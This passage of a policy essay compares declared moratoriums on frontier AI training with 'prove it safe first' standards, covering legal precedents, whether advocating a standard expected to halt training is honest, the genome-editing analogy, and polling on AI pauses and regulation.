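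Much of the majority's reasoning concerned a ban that the FDA did not want. The statute required the agency to ensure that the products it regulated were safe and effective for their intended use. The FDA had found that cigarettes were extremely dangerous, so if the statute covered them, the agency would have to take them off the market. But since 1965 Congress had passed six tobacco laws on labels, advertising and similar matters, all on the assumption that cigarettes would stay on sale. The majority concluded that Congress could not have meant the statute to cover cigarettes. The FDA had argued that a sudden ban would harm addicted smokers and create a black market, but the Court replied that only the product's safety mattered under the statute. The four dissenters thought the agency could weigh those harms and choose a milder remedy.

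An agency that tried to apply an old safety statute to AI could have the same problem. If it announced that nobody could show a frontier model to be safe, it would admit that its standard amounted to a ban, and a court would ask whether Congress had authorized one. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court demanded clear authorization from Congress when a regulator set emission limits that power companies could meet only by generating less electricity from coal. The Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic's models had a similar weakness because it rested on a disputed reading of the law.

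A new AI statute would not have this problem if it stated plainly that it covers frontier models and that a developer without the required evidence must wait. If Congress wanted a safety standard without a general halt, it could also rule out a total ban in the statute. It did this for tobacco in 2009, when it gave the FDA power over tobacco but prohibited the agency from banning all cigarettes or requiring their nicotine to be reduced to zero.

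The same 2009 law shows how much an agency can refuse once Congress has given it the authority. A company must show that selling a new tobacco product would be appropriate for the protection of public health. After applying the law to e-cigarettes, the FDA rejected applications for about a million flavored products. It wanted reliable evidence that flavors helped adult smokers switch from cigarettes enough to outweigh the flavors' appeal to young people, and hardly any applicant had run such a study.

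Two small makers of vaping liquids, whose applications the FDA had refused, argued that the agency had misled them about what evidence it wanted and had in effect banned flavors without announcing it. A federal appeals court agreed by ten votes to six, describing the application process as a "wild goose chase". In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), the Supreme Court unanimously set that decision aside. It found that the refusals were consistent enough with the FDA's earlier guidance, which had left open what kind of study would be enough. It sent the case back on the narrower question of whether it mattered that the agency had ignored the companies' marketing plans after calling such plans important.

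A regulator with clear authority can reject nearly every applicant, case by case, without declaring a ban. It helped the FDA that applicants could meet its standard. It had already authorized several tobacco-flavored and menthol e-cigarettes, though no fruit or dessert flavors. An AI regulator that had never approved anyone would find it harder to show that it was judging applications on their merits. It would also have to enforce its refusals. The FDA let many e-cigarettes stay on sale while it considered applications, and shops kept selling large numbers of unauthorized ones afterward.

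Courts are less suspicious of legislatures than of agencies. In the California nuclear case, the Supreme Court declined to look for the state's "true motive". If Congress has the power to halt frontier training openly, a court is unlikely to strike down a safety statute just because some of its supporters hoped for a halt.

A declared moratorium carries legal risks of its own. Due process requires a criminal law to be clear about what it forbids, and courts apply that rule more strictly to laws that carry prison terms than to civil licensing. A defendant facing 20 years in prison could argue that "most domains or tasks" is too vague. Companies might also claim that the government had taken their property without compensation. In 2002, the Supreme Court held that a 32-month ban on building near Lake Tahoe did not automatically entitle landowners to compensation, but it suggested that a moratorium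 of more than a year might deserve special skepticism.

### Which form is more likely to hold

A safety standard written by Congress is much stronger in law than one that an agency derives from an older statute, so the comparison needs a separate column for each, plus one for a statutory moratorium.

| | Declared moratorium (S. 5493, S. 4214) | Safety standard in a new AI statute (Aguirre's wording) | Safety standard under an older statute |
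|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | New act of Congress | New act of Congress | Doubtful if the effect is a ban |
| What a company has to work out | Whether its system or building fits a definition | What evidence the authority will accept | What evidence the agency will accept, and whether the law applies at all |
| Who can end the halt | Congress, or the new department in the case of the S. 5493 pause | The authority, if a developer has the evidence; otherwise Congress | The agency, a court or a new administration |
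| Where lobbying would concentrate | Congress | The authority and its rules | The agency and the White House |
| Most likely court challenge | Vague criminal definitions, or taking of property | Inconsistent or badly explained refusals | Lack of authority |
| Fit with a treaty | Good if it limits something inspectors can count | Depends on trust in foreign regulators | Poor, because the next administration can reverse it |

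How clear a moratorium is depends on how it defines what it covers. The 10^25 threshold and the 20-megawatt limit in Sanders's two bills are easy to apply, so a company would know before starting work whether it was covered. The precursor traits are at least as vague as "high assurance", and executives could go to prison if their company misjudges them, whereas misjudging a licensing standard usually leads only to a refusal.

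Lobbyists would find an enacted moratorium hard to remove. Repeal requires majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. The same obstacles make a moratorium hard to pass. A safety standard may be easier to pass because legislators can support it whether or not they think developers can meet it. But companies could later press the authority enforcing the standard to accept weaker evidence, and it could do so without a vote in Congress. They could also ask for a friendlier official to run the authority.

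The Sanders-Casar pause would continue until the new department was fully staffed, so AI companies would want Congress to fund it quickly. This is unusual, because regulated industries often gain when an agency lacks staff. The companies would then have strong reason to lobby for lenient rules. Opponents of AI might try to keep the department underfunded to prolong the pause, although most of them presumably also want a strong regulator.

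A numerical limit has a clear advantage in a treaty because foreign inspectors can check it without agreeing about whether a model is safe. Scher and colleagues built their draft agreement around caps on computation and inspections of chips. Under Aguirre's wording, each country would have to trust the other's regulator to judge alignment honestly, and each regulator would be under pressure to approve its own country's companies. Treaties based on standards can work in other fields. Countries that belong to the Chicago Convention on civil aviation generally recognize one another's certificates of airworthiness if these meet minimum standards. But that trust has limits, as China showed in March 2019 when it grounded the Boeing 737 MAX two days before the United States did.

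Both of Sanders's bills try to extend their restrictions abroad. S. 5493 would have the new department work with the State Department toward international agreements to ban superintelligence. S. 4214 would instead apply pressure by prohibiting the export of computing hardware for AI data centers, or for training and running models at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those that would lift the American moratorium. Those laws cover union jobs and community vetoes, so hardly any country would qualify at first, and the United States would be demanding laws it had not yet passed. Allies would lose access to American chips along with rivals, which could make them less willing to negotiate.

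Casar acknowledged that some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Such an agreement looks unlikely under the current administration. The day before the bill was introduced, President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and again rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Representative Ro Khanna asked for a more limited agreement with China on "basic inspections and safety standards".

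Sanders and Casar could borrow Aguirre's wording, as Marcus suggests, and still keep their pause. They could make it the exit condition, so that work above 10^25 operations stayed paused until a developer had persuaded the department with high assurance, even if the department filled its posts quickly. Inspectors from other countries could check compliance with the cap in the meantime. The halt would probably last much longer than under the current text, and legislators would know when they voted that it might.

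## Whether it is honest to seek a halt through a safety standard

If a supporter of a safety standard expects every developer to fail it but presents it as ordinary product regulation, legislators may vote for it without knowing that its main effect might be to stop frontier training. The LessWrong commenter who told Akash Wasil in April 2023 to "say that" if he wanted a ban made an early version of this complaint. The complaint does not apply to MIRI's researchers or PauseAI, who say openly that training would stop.

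### Leahy and Alfour's accusation

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour (2023) of the AI company Conjecture made the accusation at length that October in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*. They had discussed moratoriums with AI safety researchers, investors and politicians, and thought too many of them believed that stopping progress toward artificial general intelligence would be best but was infeasible. These people therefore asked for something milder and avoided saying anything extreme enough to lose them influence.

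The post was aimed at supporters of voluntary scaling policies like the one Anthropic had published a month earlier, but the same reasoning could lead someone to ask for a legal safety standard. Leahy and Alfour wrote that many people endorsed these policies much more loudly than they voiced their private belief that "in a saner world" the work would already have stopped. Others then told Leahy and Alfour that their view was a minority one even within AI safety. The two singled out Paul Christiano, a researcher who had helped develop the policies, as "the loudest silence".

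They counted hiding a belief as lying if it predictably leads people to believe something false, whatever the intention. In a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, Alfour also counted omissions and even accidents as lies. He allowed exceptions, such as misleading a murderer who asks where a friend is, but wanted extremely high standards when the subject is human extinction.

Leahy and Alfour also argued that silence is bad strategy, because each person who keeps quiet makes an open call for a halt look more extreme and so makes it harder for the next person to speak up. If many well-placed people spoke at once, it would be easier for each of them. This could explain why a community might contain many people who want a halt and few who say so, but the evidence that it did came from private conversations that readers can't check.

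That same month, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum gave similar advice in public, recommending that pause campaigners copy the groups that block new housing in England. The writer said these groups ask for affordable homes and protected habitats instead of saying they oppose houses, and that few houses get built. AI campaigners could likewise ask that companies prove their models safe and submit to audits, ethics reviews and economic analyses. The writer admitted that these requirements might be hard to meet and thought they should be.

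The writer wanted safe progress, not an end to it, so this was not an admission of bad faith. But the housing campaigns are a poor model for anyone who cares about candor, because they work partly by hiding the total effect of their demands. One reader also doubted the tactics, pointing out that campaigners against nuclear power had opposed it openly.

### Second-best policies and unspoken views

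Another reader answered Leahy and Alfour with an example about wages. Someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can campaign for $15 because it is more likely to pass, and this is not dishonest unless they hide their preference for $20. The example works for a scaling policy that would restrict companies less than a halt would. It fits an affirmative safety requirement less well, because the requirement might have the same effect as a halt. That is more like campaigning for a "$15 minimum wage" with a formula that the campaigner expects to produce $20, and the campaigner should say what the formula does.

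Christiano's views were public. On the day of the accusation, he published *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), which said that the safest action in an ideal world would be to pause immediately until developers were better prepared. He did not want a pause to be the only option, because it would be costly and politically difficult. He also wrote that governments that shared his view of the risk should already have rules that would "often lead to temporary pauses or slowdowns in practice". These rules might require better security or risk evaluations before anyone trained a larger model, and some of these measures could take a long time. A legislator who read this would know that such a rule was likely to pause or slow development.

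That month, Holden Karnofsky was similarly open in *We're Not Ready* about wanting an immediate pause. He worried that people might mistake his lack of active campaigning for opposition to a pause, and thought supporters of scaling policies should be open about such views.

Someone might also sincerely think that a safety standard is better than the kind of pause a government would actually adopt. One commenter on Leahy and Alfour's post, who warned that the figures were rough and not well considered, put the chance of catastrophe at 35%. The commenter estimated that this would fall to 25% with a pause on scaling by executive order in 2024, 5% with a well-designed regulator that required safety arguments, and 3% with a full international pause of at least ten years. Someone who believed these figures could campaign for the regulator without hiding anything.

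Other replies discussed how much of their views people have to volunteer. One commenter noted that nobody has a duty to report every belief, since people don't tell each new acquaintance which supplements they take. Another described policy staff who promote AI regulation by citing biological weapons while privately worrying more about an AI takeover. This second commenter considered such omissions normal in politics, but said a staff member who understated the takeover risk when asked directly would be lying. The commenter was still troubled that advisers might hold back their most serious warning to protect their credibility.

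Advocates have the strongest duty to disclose what they believe the rule itself would do. A legislator can vote on a testing requirement without knowing an advocate's estimate of the chance of extinction, but needs to know whether the advocate expects anyone to pass. Leahy and Alfour are right about this, but their phrase "lying for personal gain" goes too far, since a person may want influence to prevent a catastrophe, and leaving a belief unsaid is different from denying it.

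### Whether candor costs influence

Many people in policy work seem to expect to suffer for speaking openly. A technical researcher commenting on *Holly Elmore's Shortform* wrote that the policy professionals they had met were "infinitely scared" to mention extinction risk or a pause. The commenter who had written about policy staff had heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing this way. Nate Soares of MIRI thinks speakers cause part of the problem. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argued that listeners notice when people are ashamed of their concerns and take them less seriously.

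ControlAI offers some evidence for Soares's view. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, ControlAI's team of three spoke about extinction and persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to support AI safety measures publicly. But it is easier to be open about danger than about a halt. The parliamentarians did not have to accept that frontier training would stop, and some might have refused to support the measures if they had been told it would.

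### What "not until it is shown safe" commits a speaker to

Suppose an official closes a bridge until an engineer has inspected it, knowing that no engineer is free this month. The inspection is not a pretext, because the bridge should stay closed for now and reopen if it passes, and the official's order states this. But if the official expects no engineer to be available for ten years and doesn't mention it, people who plan their journeys around the order will have good reason to complain.

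The same defense applies to someone who says that nobody should train a frontier model until its developer has shown it to be safe. This can be the speaker's complete view, even if the wait may be long. It is a pretext if the speaker would reject evidence of safety when it came. A person who opposes AI mainly because it will eliminate jobs, or who considers superintelligence immoral, would probably still want the halt after a perfect safety case.

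A discussion in the Effective Altruism Forum's *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, held that September, also raised the question of what developers would have to prove. Holly Elmore, a campaigner for a pause, had called for a global moratorium on frontier models until it was safe to proceed, with companies bearing the burden of proof. One reader objected that inventors had rarely borne that burden, and that governments had restricted leaded gasoline and asbestos, for example, only after seeing the harm. Another reader suggested dividing the burden so that critics had to show that AI could be dangerous in principle, which this reader thought they had done, and manufacturers then had to show that each system was safe.

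The first reader found this reasonable but thought a pause seemed to require proof that AI in the abstract can be safe, while an "FDA for new AIs" would require proof that a particular system is safe. The reader admitted that the line was blurry but thought it favored targeted regulation over a general pause. One reply defended the general demand by pointing out that countries don't negotiate a separate treaty for each model of nuclear weapon. Another said the difference was mostly semantic, because any real pause would let a developer go ahead after proving its own system safe.

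The last reply is largely right about the law, since a ban with exceptions and a license requirement both forbid training by default, but the two demands require different evidence. If a supporter thinks no model built with current methods can be trusted, testing one model won't remove the doubt. A supporter who then calls the rule a case-by-case review implies that a careful company could pass, while believing that none could. An honest supporter would say whether the doubt is about a particular model or every model of its kind.

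### Signs of sincerity

A listener can't know what a supporter of the standard would do if good evidence arrived. But it is a sign of honesty if the supporter specifies what evidence would be enough, says that nobody can supply it yet, and backs work to produce it.

Wasil's 2023 post does fairly well, since it shows all three signs. However, he admitted that nobody had concrete answers only in a footnote, where readers could easily miss a point that could stop an industry. His later paper with Andrea Miotti stated in the main text that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety. ControlAI's 2025 licensing scheme does worse because it required a safety case for every AI system without saying whether anyone could make one for a frontier model.

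Anthony Aguirre's wording sets a standard of proof but doesn't specify what evidence would meet it, so a reader of that wording alone could not tell whether he expected a halt. He had published his preference elsewhere, but anyone who copied his wording into a bill would need to be equally open about theirs.

Someone can also demand proof of safety without expecting a halt. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay against preapproval, quotes Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, as saying the administration was considering releasing advanced models only after they had been "proven safe", like a drug. The framework the administration ordered in June 2026 was voluntary and required no such proof. Hassett may have meant ordinary testing, so legislators should ask what a speaker means by "proven" before inferring a hidden ban.

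None of the signs is conclusive. A supporter could name evidence that nobody can produce, such as a guarantee of safety. A sincere person might be unable to name any evidence because the science doesn't exist yet, or might oppose some safety research because it requires training more powerful models. The second sign is the most useful test of honesty, since anyone who expects a halt can say so. The other two help a listener judge whether the halt could end.

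### Kant's publicity principle

In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), Immanuel Kant argued that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. Rebellion fails this test, he wrote, because rebels would ruin their own plan if they declared in advance that subjects may overthrow their ruler. A ruler, however, can announce that he will punish rebellion without undermining his aim.

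The example also shows a weakness in the test. A rebel against a tyrant needs secrecy because the tyrant has an army, which has little to do with who is in the right. Kant accepted that a principle could survive publicity and still be unjust, since someone with enough power doesn't need to hide anything. Some legitimate policies also require secrecy in particular cases. A legislature can openly debate whether to allow surprise inspections, even though an inspector can't announce one beforehand. It is therefore safer to treat a policy that depends on a hidden aim as suspect than to condemn it automatically.

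The test can be applied to an affirmative safety requirement by supposing that its sponsor tells a hearing, "I expect no company to pass for ten years." The sponsor loses nothing by saying so if the bill would still pass, and if it would fail, it was relying on legislators' ignorance. The sponsor might reply that lobbyists would exploit the admission, much as the tyrant would exploit the rebels' announcement. But legislators and voters are entitled to know what a law is likely to do, and their claim is stronger than the tyrant's claim to know the rebels' plans.

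Kant added a second principle, that policies which need publicity to succeed are consistent with justice. A safety standard meant to encourage research is such a policy, because companies can only work toward the evidence if they know what the regulator will accept. A standard meant to block them indefinitely works just as well if nobody explains the criteria for meeting it, so a supporter's willingness to publish those criteria is some evidence of good faith.

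Opponents face the same test. An opponent who sincerely believes that a bill would stop training should say so. But some may call every binding standard a ban, even when companies could comply, because the word frightens legislators. That tactic would fail if they announced it, because nobody would believe their next warning. Much like a sincere supporter, a sincere opponent can identify the clause that nobody can satisfy, can name a binding standard they would accept, and will stop calling the bill a ban if legislators remove the clause.

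The industry groups that fought SB 1047 did identify a clause, but it counts against them that they repeated the charge after legislators had made the clause optional. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues more openly, from the harm caused by delay, and a legislator can weigh that argument without guessing at anyone's motives. For example, the FDA approved propranolol, a heart drug, three years after it became available in Europe and took another decade to approve it for high blood pressure.

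A developer that calls a safety standard a ban also concedes that it cannot show its model's risk is below the limit. It can consistently add that the limit is too strict or that the regulator wants too much certainty. That would be an argument about how much risk the public should accept, which is a better subject for a hearing than whether someone is hiding a ban.

### The same choice over heritable genome editing

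Scientists had a similar dispute about editing the genes of human embryos, eggs or sperm in ways that children would inherit. After an international summit in December 2015, the organizers declared that it would be irresponsible to create children this way before researchers had resolved the safety questions and there was "broad societal consensus" about the proposed use. They said no proposed use met these conditions yet, but they did not use the word "moratorium", as *After China's gene-edited baby debacle, CRISPR scientists want a moratorium* (2019) points out.

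In 2017, a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine set out strict criteria for clinical trials of heritable editing in *Human Genome Editing*. A trial would need a serious disease to prevent, no reasonable alternative, credible evidence on risks and benefits, and plans to follow the health of later generations, among other things. The committee reasoned that caution did not have to mean prohibition, because some couples might have no other way to have a healthy child genetically related to both of them. It acknowledged that some people thought nobody could ever meet the criteria, and said that in that case heritable editing should not be permitted.

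The committee was therefore open about the possibility that its standard would work as a ban. US law blocked such trials less openly. Since late 2015, a clause in Congress's annual spending bills had stopped the FDA from acknowledging applications for them. Even an applicant with excellent evidence had no regulator to send it to, so meeting the criteria could not lead to a trial in the United States while the clause remained.

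In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited embryos to make children resistant to HIV, and that twin girls had been born. His experiment failed the 2017 criteria, since parents have other ways to avoid passing on HIV. Four months later, *Adopt a moratorium on heritable genome editing* (Lander, Baylis and colleagues, 2019) called for countries to commit voluntarily to a global moratorium. Lander said, "We shouldn't be afraid to call it a moratorium."

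The CRISPR researchers who called for a global moratorium on heritable gene editing thought that the technique was not yet safe or effective enough for clinical use, and that society needed time to discuss whether anyone should use it. Getz and Dellaire (2019), in *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*, explain that the halt would cover pregnancies and births but not laboratory research or the editing of non-reproductive cells. Researchers could therefore keep gathering the missing evidence, which would be harder under a halt to AI training. Genetic Literacy Project's *Top CRISPR researchers want global moratorium on heritable gene editing* (2019) reports that the researchers suggested a five-year halt. After that, a country could permit a particular use if it gave public notice, consulted other countries, judged the use justified and found broad support among its own people.

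The two approaches were similar in that both would have stopped clinical use immediately and allowed for it later. The moratorium had the advantage of ruling out every case for a fixed period, whereas criteria let a researcher claim that his own case qualifies. Critics quoted in BioNews' *Call for temporary ban on heritable genome editing in humans* doubted that a moratorium would have deterred He, who had acted secretly and against a clear scientific consensus. Their objection is about enforcement and would apply equally to criteria.

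The US academies and Britain's Royal Society responded by leading an international commission to develop standards, and the World Health Organization convened its own expert committee. The commission reported in 2020 that nobody should attempt a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers could reliably make precise changes without unwanted ones, which they could not yet do. It also described how a country might eventually approve a first use. The organizers of a third summit, in London in 2023, called heritable editing "unacceptable at this time", again without declaring a moratorium. In May 2025, three cell and gene therapy organizations, one of them an industry group, called for a ten-year moratorium, twice as long as Lander's group had suggested.

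## Public support for "prove it safe first" and for a pause

Far more Americans support safety standards for AI than want companies to stop developing it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national survey of adults published on September 30, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards, "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed this. When given four options for what US companies should do, 30% chose "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" and 47% chose slowing down. The other 23% chose one of the remaining two options or gave no opinion.

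At least 56% of adults (86 minus 30) must therefore have supported the standards without choosing to stop. The two questions took different forms, so the milder sound of "standards" compared with "stop" can't alone explain the gap. The second question allowed only one answer, so a person who would accept a stop but preferred a slowdown counts only toward the 47%. If the pollsters had asked separately whether people supported or opposed stopping, more than 30% would probably have supported it.

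The proposals also differed in substance. A company that meets a standard can carry on. The question did not specify how strict the standard would be or what would happen if no company met it. Even the "stop" answer was weaker than a demand for proof of safety, because the halt would end once someone could evaluate the systems, even if the evaluation found them unsafe.

Live interviewers for the Quinnipiac University Poll call random landline and cell phone numbers. The university pays for all its polls, according to a methodology note (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026).

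### Support for slowing down

*Will AI harm humans?*, CBS News' September 18, 2026 report on its own poll, found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so fear of AI doesn't automatically lead people to support a halt.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28. Sixty-four percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8% too slowly, according to Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Seventy-six percent of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said it was developing too quickly. Another 27% of adults thought the pace was about right, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). The two organizations fund their joint polls themselves, according to AP-NORC's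 *Survey Methodology* (2026).

This question was about pace, not any policy. Someone can think AI is moving too fast and still oppose a pause because Chinese companies would keep going, which is President Trump's reason for rejecting a slowdown. The public seems less concerned about Chinese competition. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

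In 2023, only 49% of people in the nonprofit Sentience Institute's AIMS survey thought AI development was too fast, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*. The increase since then is probably smaller than it looks, because 19% of the AIMS sample were uncertain and hardly anyone in the AP-NORC poll was. Among people with an opinion, about 60% said "too fast" in 2023 and 65% did in 2026.

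### Superhuman AI "until proven safe"

The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute between September 29 and October 5, 2025. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) defines superhuman AI as systems that significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Before answering, respondents read this definition and a sentence on each side of the controversy. They also read that many researchers thought superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks, which may have made some respondents more cautious.

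The firm classed 64% of adults as "not bought in" on superhuman AI. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop it, and 34% thought developers should do so only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Both groups oppose building superhuman AI today, but the 30% would presumably still object if a developer produced evidence that it could meet those conditions.

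Fortune (2025) merged the two groups, reporting that 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it was provably safe. It took this as general agreement with the moratorium in the institute's Statement on Superintelligence, released at the same time. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence", apparently because only 5% supported the current unregulated development. That conclusion doesn't follow, because the same survey classed 16% of adults as "bought in" on superhuman AI, meaning they would let companies develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible.

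Expert-level AI is closer to what companies are training now. The survey defined it as autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled professionals across a wide range of tasks, and 56% of adults were "not bought in". Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarized this as opposition to human-level AI until developers can prove it safe and controllable, although the 56% again includes people who never want it.

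Bryson Gillette also asked how far people supported each of several approaches to AI development. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until safety is proven. More than a third of adults must have supported both, even though a pause would stop the development that regulation would allow. Among people who work in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, yet heavy regulation was that group's most popular approach. These answers show which approaches people find acceptable, but not which one they would choose.

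In late September 2026, the firm ran its own survey of 1,000 registered voters. According to *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026), 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI, which the firm defined as AI smarter than humans at nearly everything.

### When voters must choose between a pause and standards

Support for a pause depends heavily on which alternatives pollsters offer. In the summer of 2025, the survey company Verasight told 1,509 US adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that can outperform humans at most tasks, "until stronger regulations are in place". According to *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support*, 67% favored the idea, 16% opposed it and 17% were not sure. The question mentioned experts who wanted a pause but none who opposed it. The proposed pause would also end once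 stronger regulations were in place, even if no one had shown that the systems were safe.

Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports similar support for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Because the bill combines a pause with a permanent ban on superintelligence, the 68% figure doesn't separate support for the pause from support for the ban.

The AI Policy Institute, which conducts its own polls, surveyed 1,007 likely voters online on June 10 and 11 for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). The survey asked them to choose between policies, including a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. Voters preferred this ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

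In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and 8% disagreed. So at least 61% of voters agreed with that requirement but did not choose the ban over standards. These answers can be consistent, because a system can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. Agree-or-disagree questions also tend to exaggerate support, since some people agree with most statements they hear.

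Voters were asked to choose between standards and a ban as if the two would have different effects. The standards would have required guardrails to prevent anyone from using AI to make biological weapons and AI from evading human control. If no company could build guardrails that a regulator accepted, the standards would stop the same systems as the ban. The result shows that voters prefer standards that let development continue, but it is weak evidence of their views on standards that nobody can meet.

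In the survey, support for banning local data centers depended on the alternative offered. Fifty-seven percent chose a ban over data centers with no AI rules. As the AI Policy Institute points out, support for the same ban fell to 38% when the alternative was data centers whose AI had to meet safety and other standards.

Voters also preferred a formal review like the one for new drugs to a lighter approach, by 68% to 20%. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59% to 78% across eight ways of asking, so the majority for some kind of oversight does not depend on one favorable phrase. The exact size of that majority is less certain, because the institute recruited volunteers from online panels. In its sample, concern about AI rose from 41% among voters under 35 to 73% among those 65 and older, whereas the AP-NORC poll, which used a random sample, found more concern among people under 30 than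 among those 60 and older. The questions differed, but the contrast is a reason to trust the institute's comparisons between questions more than its individual percentages.

### Polls in Britain

The polling company YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI on January 16 and 17, 2025. ControlAI's *2025 Poll Results* (2025) reports that 87% supported a safety regime for AI development, 71% a licensing regime and 60% a prohibition on AI smarter than humans. The 27-point gap between the safety regime and the prohibition is about half of Quinnipiac's gap between standards and stopping. YouGov asked about support for each measure separately, so the comparison suggests that Quinnipiac's four-way choice widened its gap. The comparison is only suggestive, because the British question concerned future systems and Quinnipiac's concerned powerful systems in general.

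ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation* (2023) reports that an earlier YouGov poll for the group, from October 2023, also found 60% support for an international treaty to ban smarter-than-human AI. According to TechRound, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found 89% support for an independent AI regulator with enforcement powers. British support for oversight is therefore similar to American support and doesn't depend on ControlAI's questions.

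Journalists can present such results as support for either regulation or a ban. TIME headlined its report on the 2025 poll *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does* (Perrigo, 2025), but also gave the page the title "Brits Want to Ban 'Smarter Than Human' AI".

| Survey | Proposal | What people could answer | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if they slow development | Support or oppose | 86% |
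| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Stop until safety can be evaluated | One of four answers | 30% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | Agree or disagree | 82% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban until research proves safety | This or no regulation | 63% |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | Temporary ban until research proves safety | This or mandatory standards | 21% |
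| Bryson Gillette, autumn 2025 | Superhuman AI only after confirmation that it is safe | One of several positions, including "never" (30%) | 34% |
| Verasight, summer 2025 | Temporary pause until stronger regulations | Favor or oppose | 67% |
| ControlAI, January 2025 | Prohibition on smarter-than-human AI | Support for a single measure | 60% |

### "Forbid" and "not allow"

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that two descriptions of the same rule can get very different support. Frankovic's *Forbid Or Allow?* recounts an experiment, published in 1941, in which Donald Rugg randomly divided a sample of Americans in half. Rugg asked one half "Do you think the United States should allow public speeches against democracy?" and asked the other half the same question with "forbid" in place of "allow". Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them.

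Rugg thought that "forbid" made the threat to civil liberties more apparent, according to Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*. Frankovic, who directed surveys at CBS News, suggests that "allow" may also imply approval, so people may say no to it without wanting a ban. People with no strong opinion may say no to either question, which counts them as opponents of the speeches if they were asked about allowing them and as opponents of a ban if they were asked about forbidding them.

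*Lack of replication or generalization?* (Silber, Tvinnereim and colleagues, 2022) reports that later researchers observed the same effect in 36 replications in ten countries. The size of the effect depends on the topic. In a 1989 American survey, 19% said the law should forbid marriages between Black and white people, while 32% said it should not allow them. The survey found almost no difference for a speech by an admitted communist, which 34% would forbid and 35% would not allow.

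The effect of wording can also depend on culture. Silber and colleagues tested a different change, replacing "allowed to speak" with "allowed the freedom to speak" in a question about an opponent of religion. Adding "freedom" raised support in the United States and four other countries, but not in the remaining six.

Nobody appears to have published a test of "forbid" against "not allow" in questions about AI. The AI Policy Institute's comparisons come closest, but it changed the alternatives and seems to have asked every respondent every version instead of splitting the sample at random. An affirmative safety requirement would suit such a test, because not allowing training until a developer has shown its model is safe is the same as forbidding it until then. If Rugg's result carried over, the "not allow" wording would get about 21 points more support. That would be a large difference, but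 much smaller than the 56 points between Quinnipiac's two results.

### Whether supporters expect a halt

These polls don't measure how many people who want proof of safety first realize that it may be impossible to provide. Quinnipiac told respondents that standards might slow development, but not that they might stop it. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should wait until they can demonstrate control, but respondents weren't told whether any company could do so.

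Some supporters probably expect a long wait. Mousicos reports that 61% of respondents to Bryson Gillette's 2026 survey thought humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI. Anyone who believes that should doubt that a company could soon demonstrate control. Most respondents to the firm's 2025 survey also supported an immediate pause until safety is proven, and the description they were given made clear that development would stop.

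Other results suggest that many people have in mind a test that companies can pass. Voters strongly preferred standards to a ban. They also favored a model based on drug review, which regularly approves new products. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found that Americans wanted safety rules and independent testing but also wanted the United States to advance in AI. In the 2025 survey, people who knew least about current AI ranked an immediate pause second among the approaches offered, while those who knew most ranked drug-style regulation first and left the pause out of their top three.

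Campaigners sometimes treat the two demands as one. Public Citizen (2026), an advocacy group, told lawmakers that voters support "aggressive regulation or prohibition of AI". Majorities support regulation, but many of the same voters rejected prohibition when the AI Policy Institute made them choose between the two.

### An experiment that could find out

A pollster could test this by describing one rule to a large random sample: companies may not train AI systems more powerful than today's until they have shown an independent regulator that the risk of catastrophe is very low. Two parts of the question would vary at random:

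1. **The verb.** A third of the sample would hear that the government should "not allow" this training until then, a third that it should "forbid" it, and a third that it should "pause" it.
2. **The drawback.** Half of each third would hear that companies might be unable to meet the requirement for years, so training would stop in the meantime. The other half would hear that the requirement would raise companies' costs.

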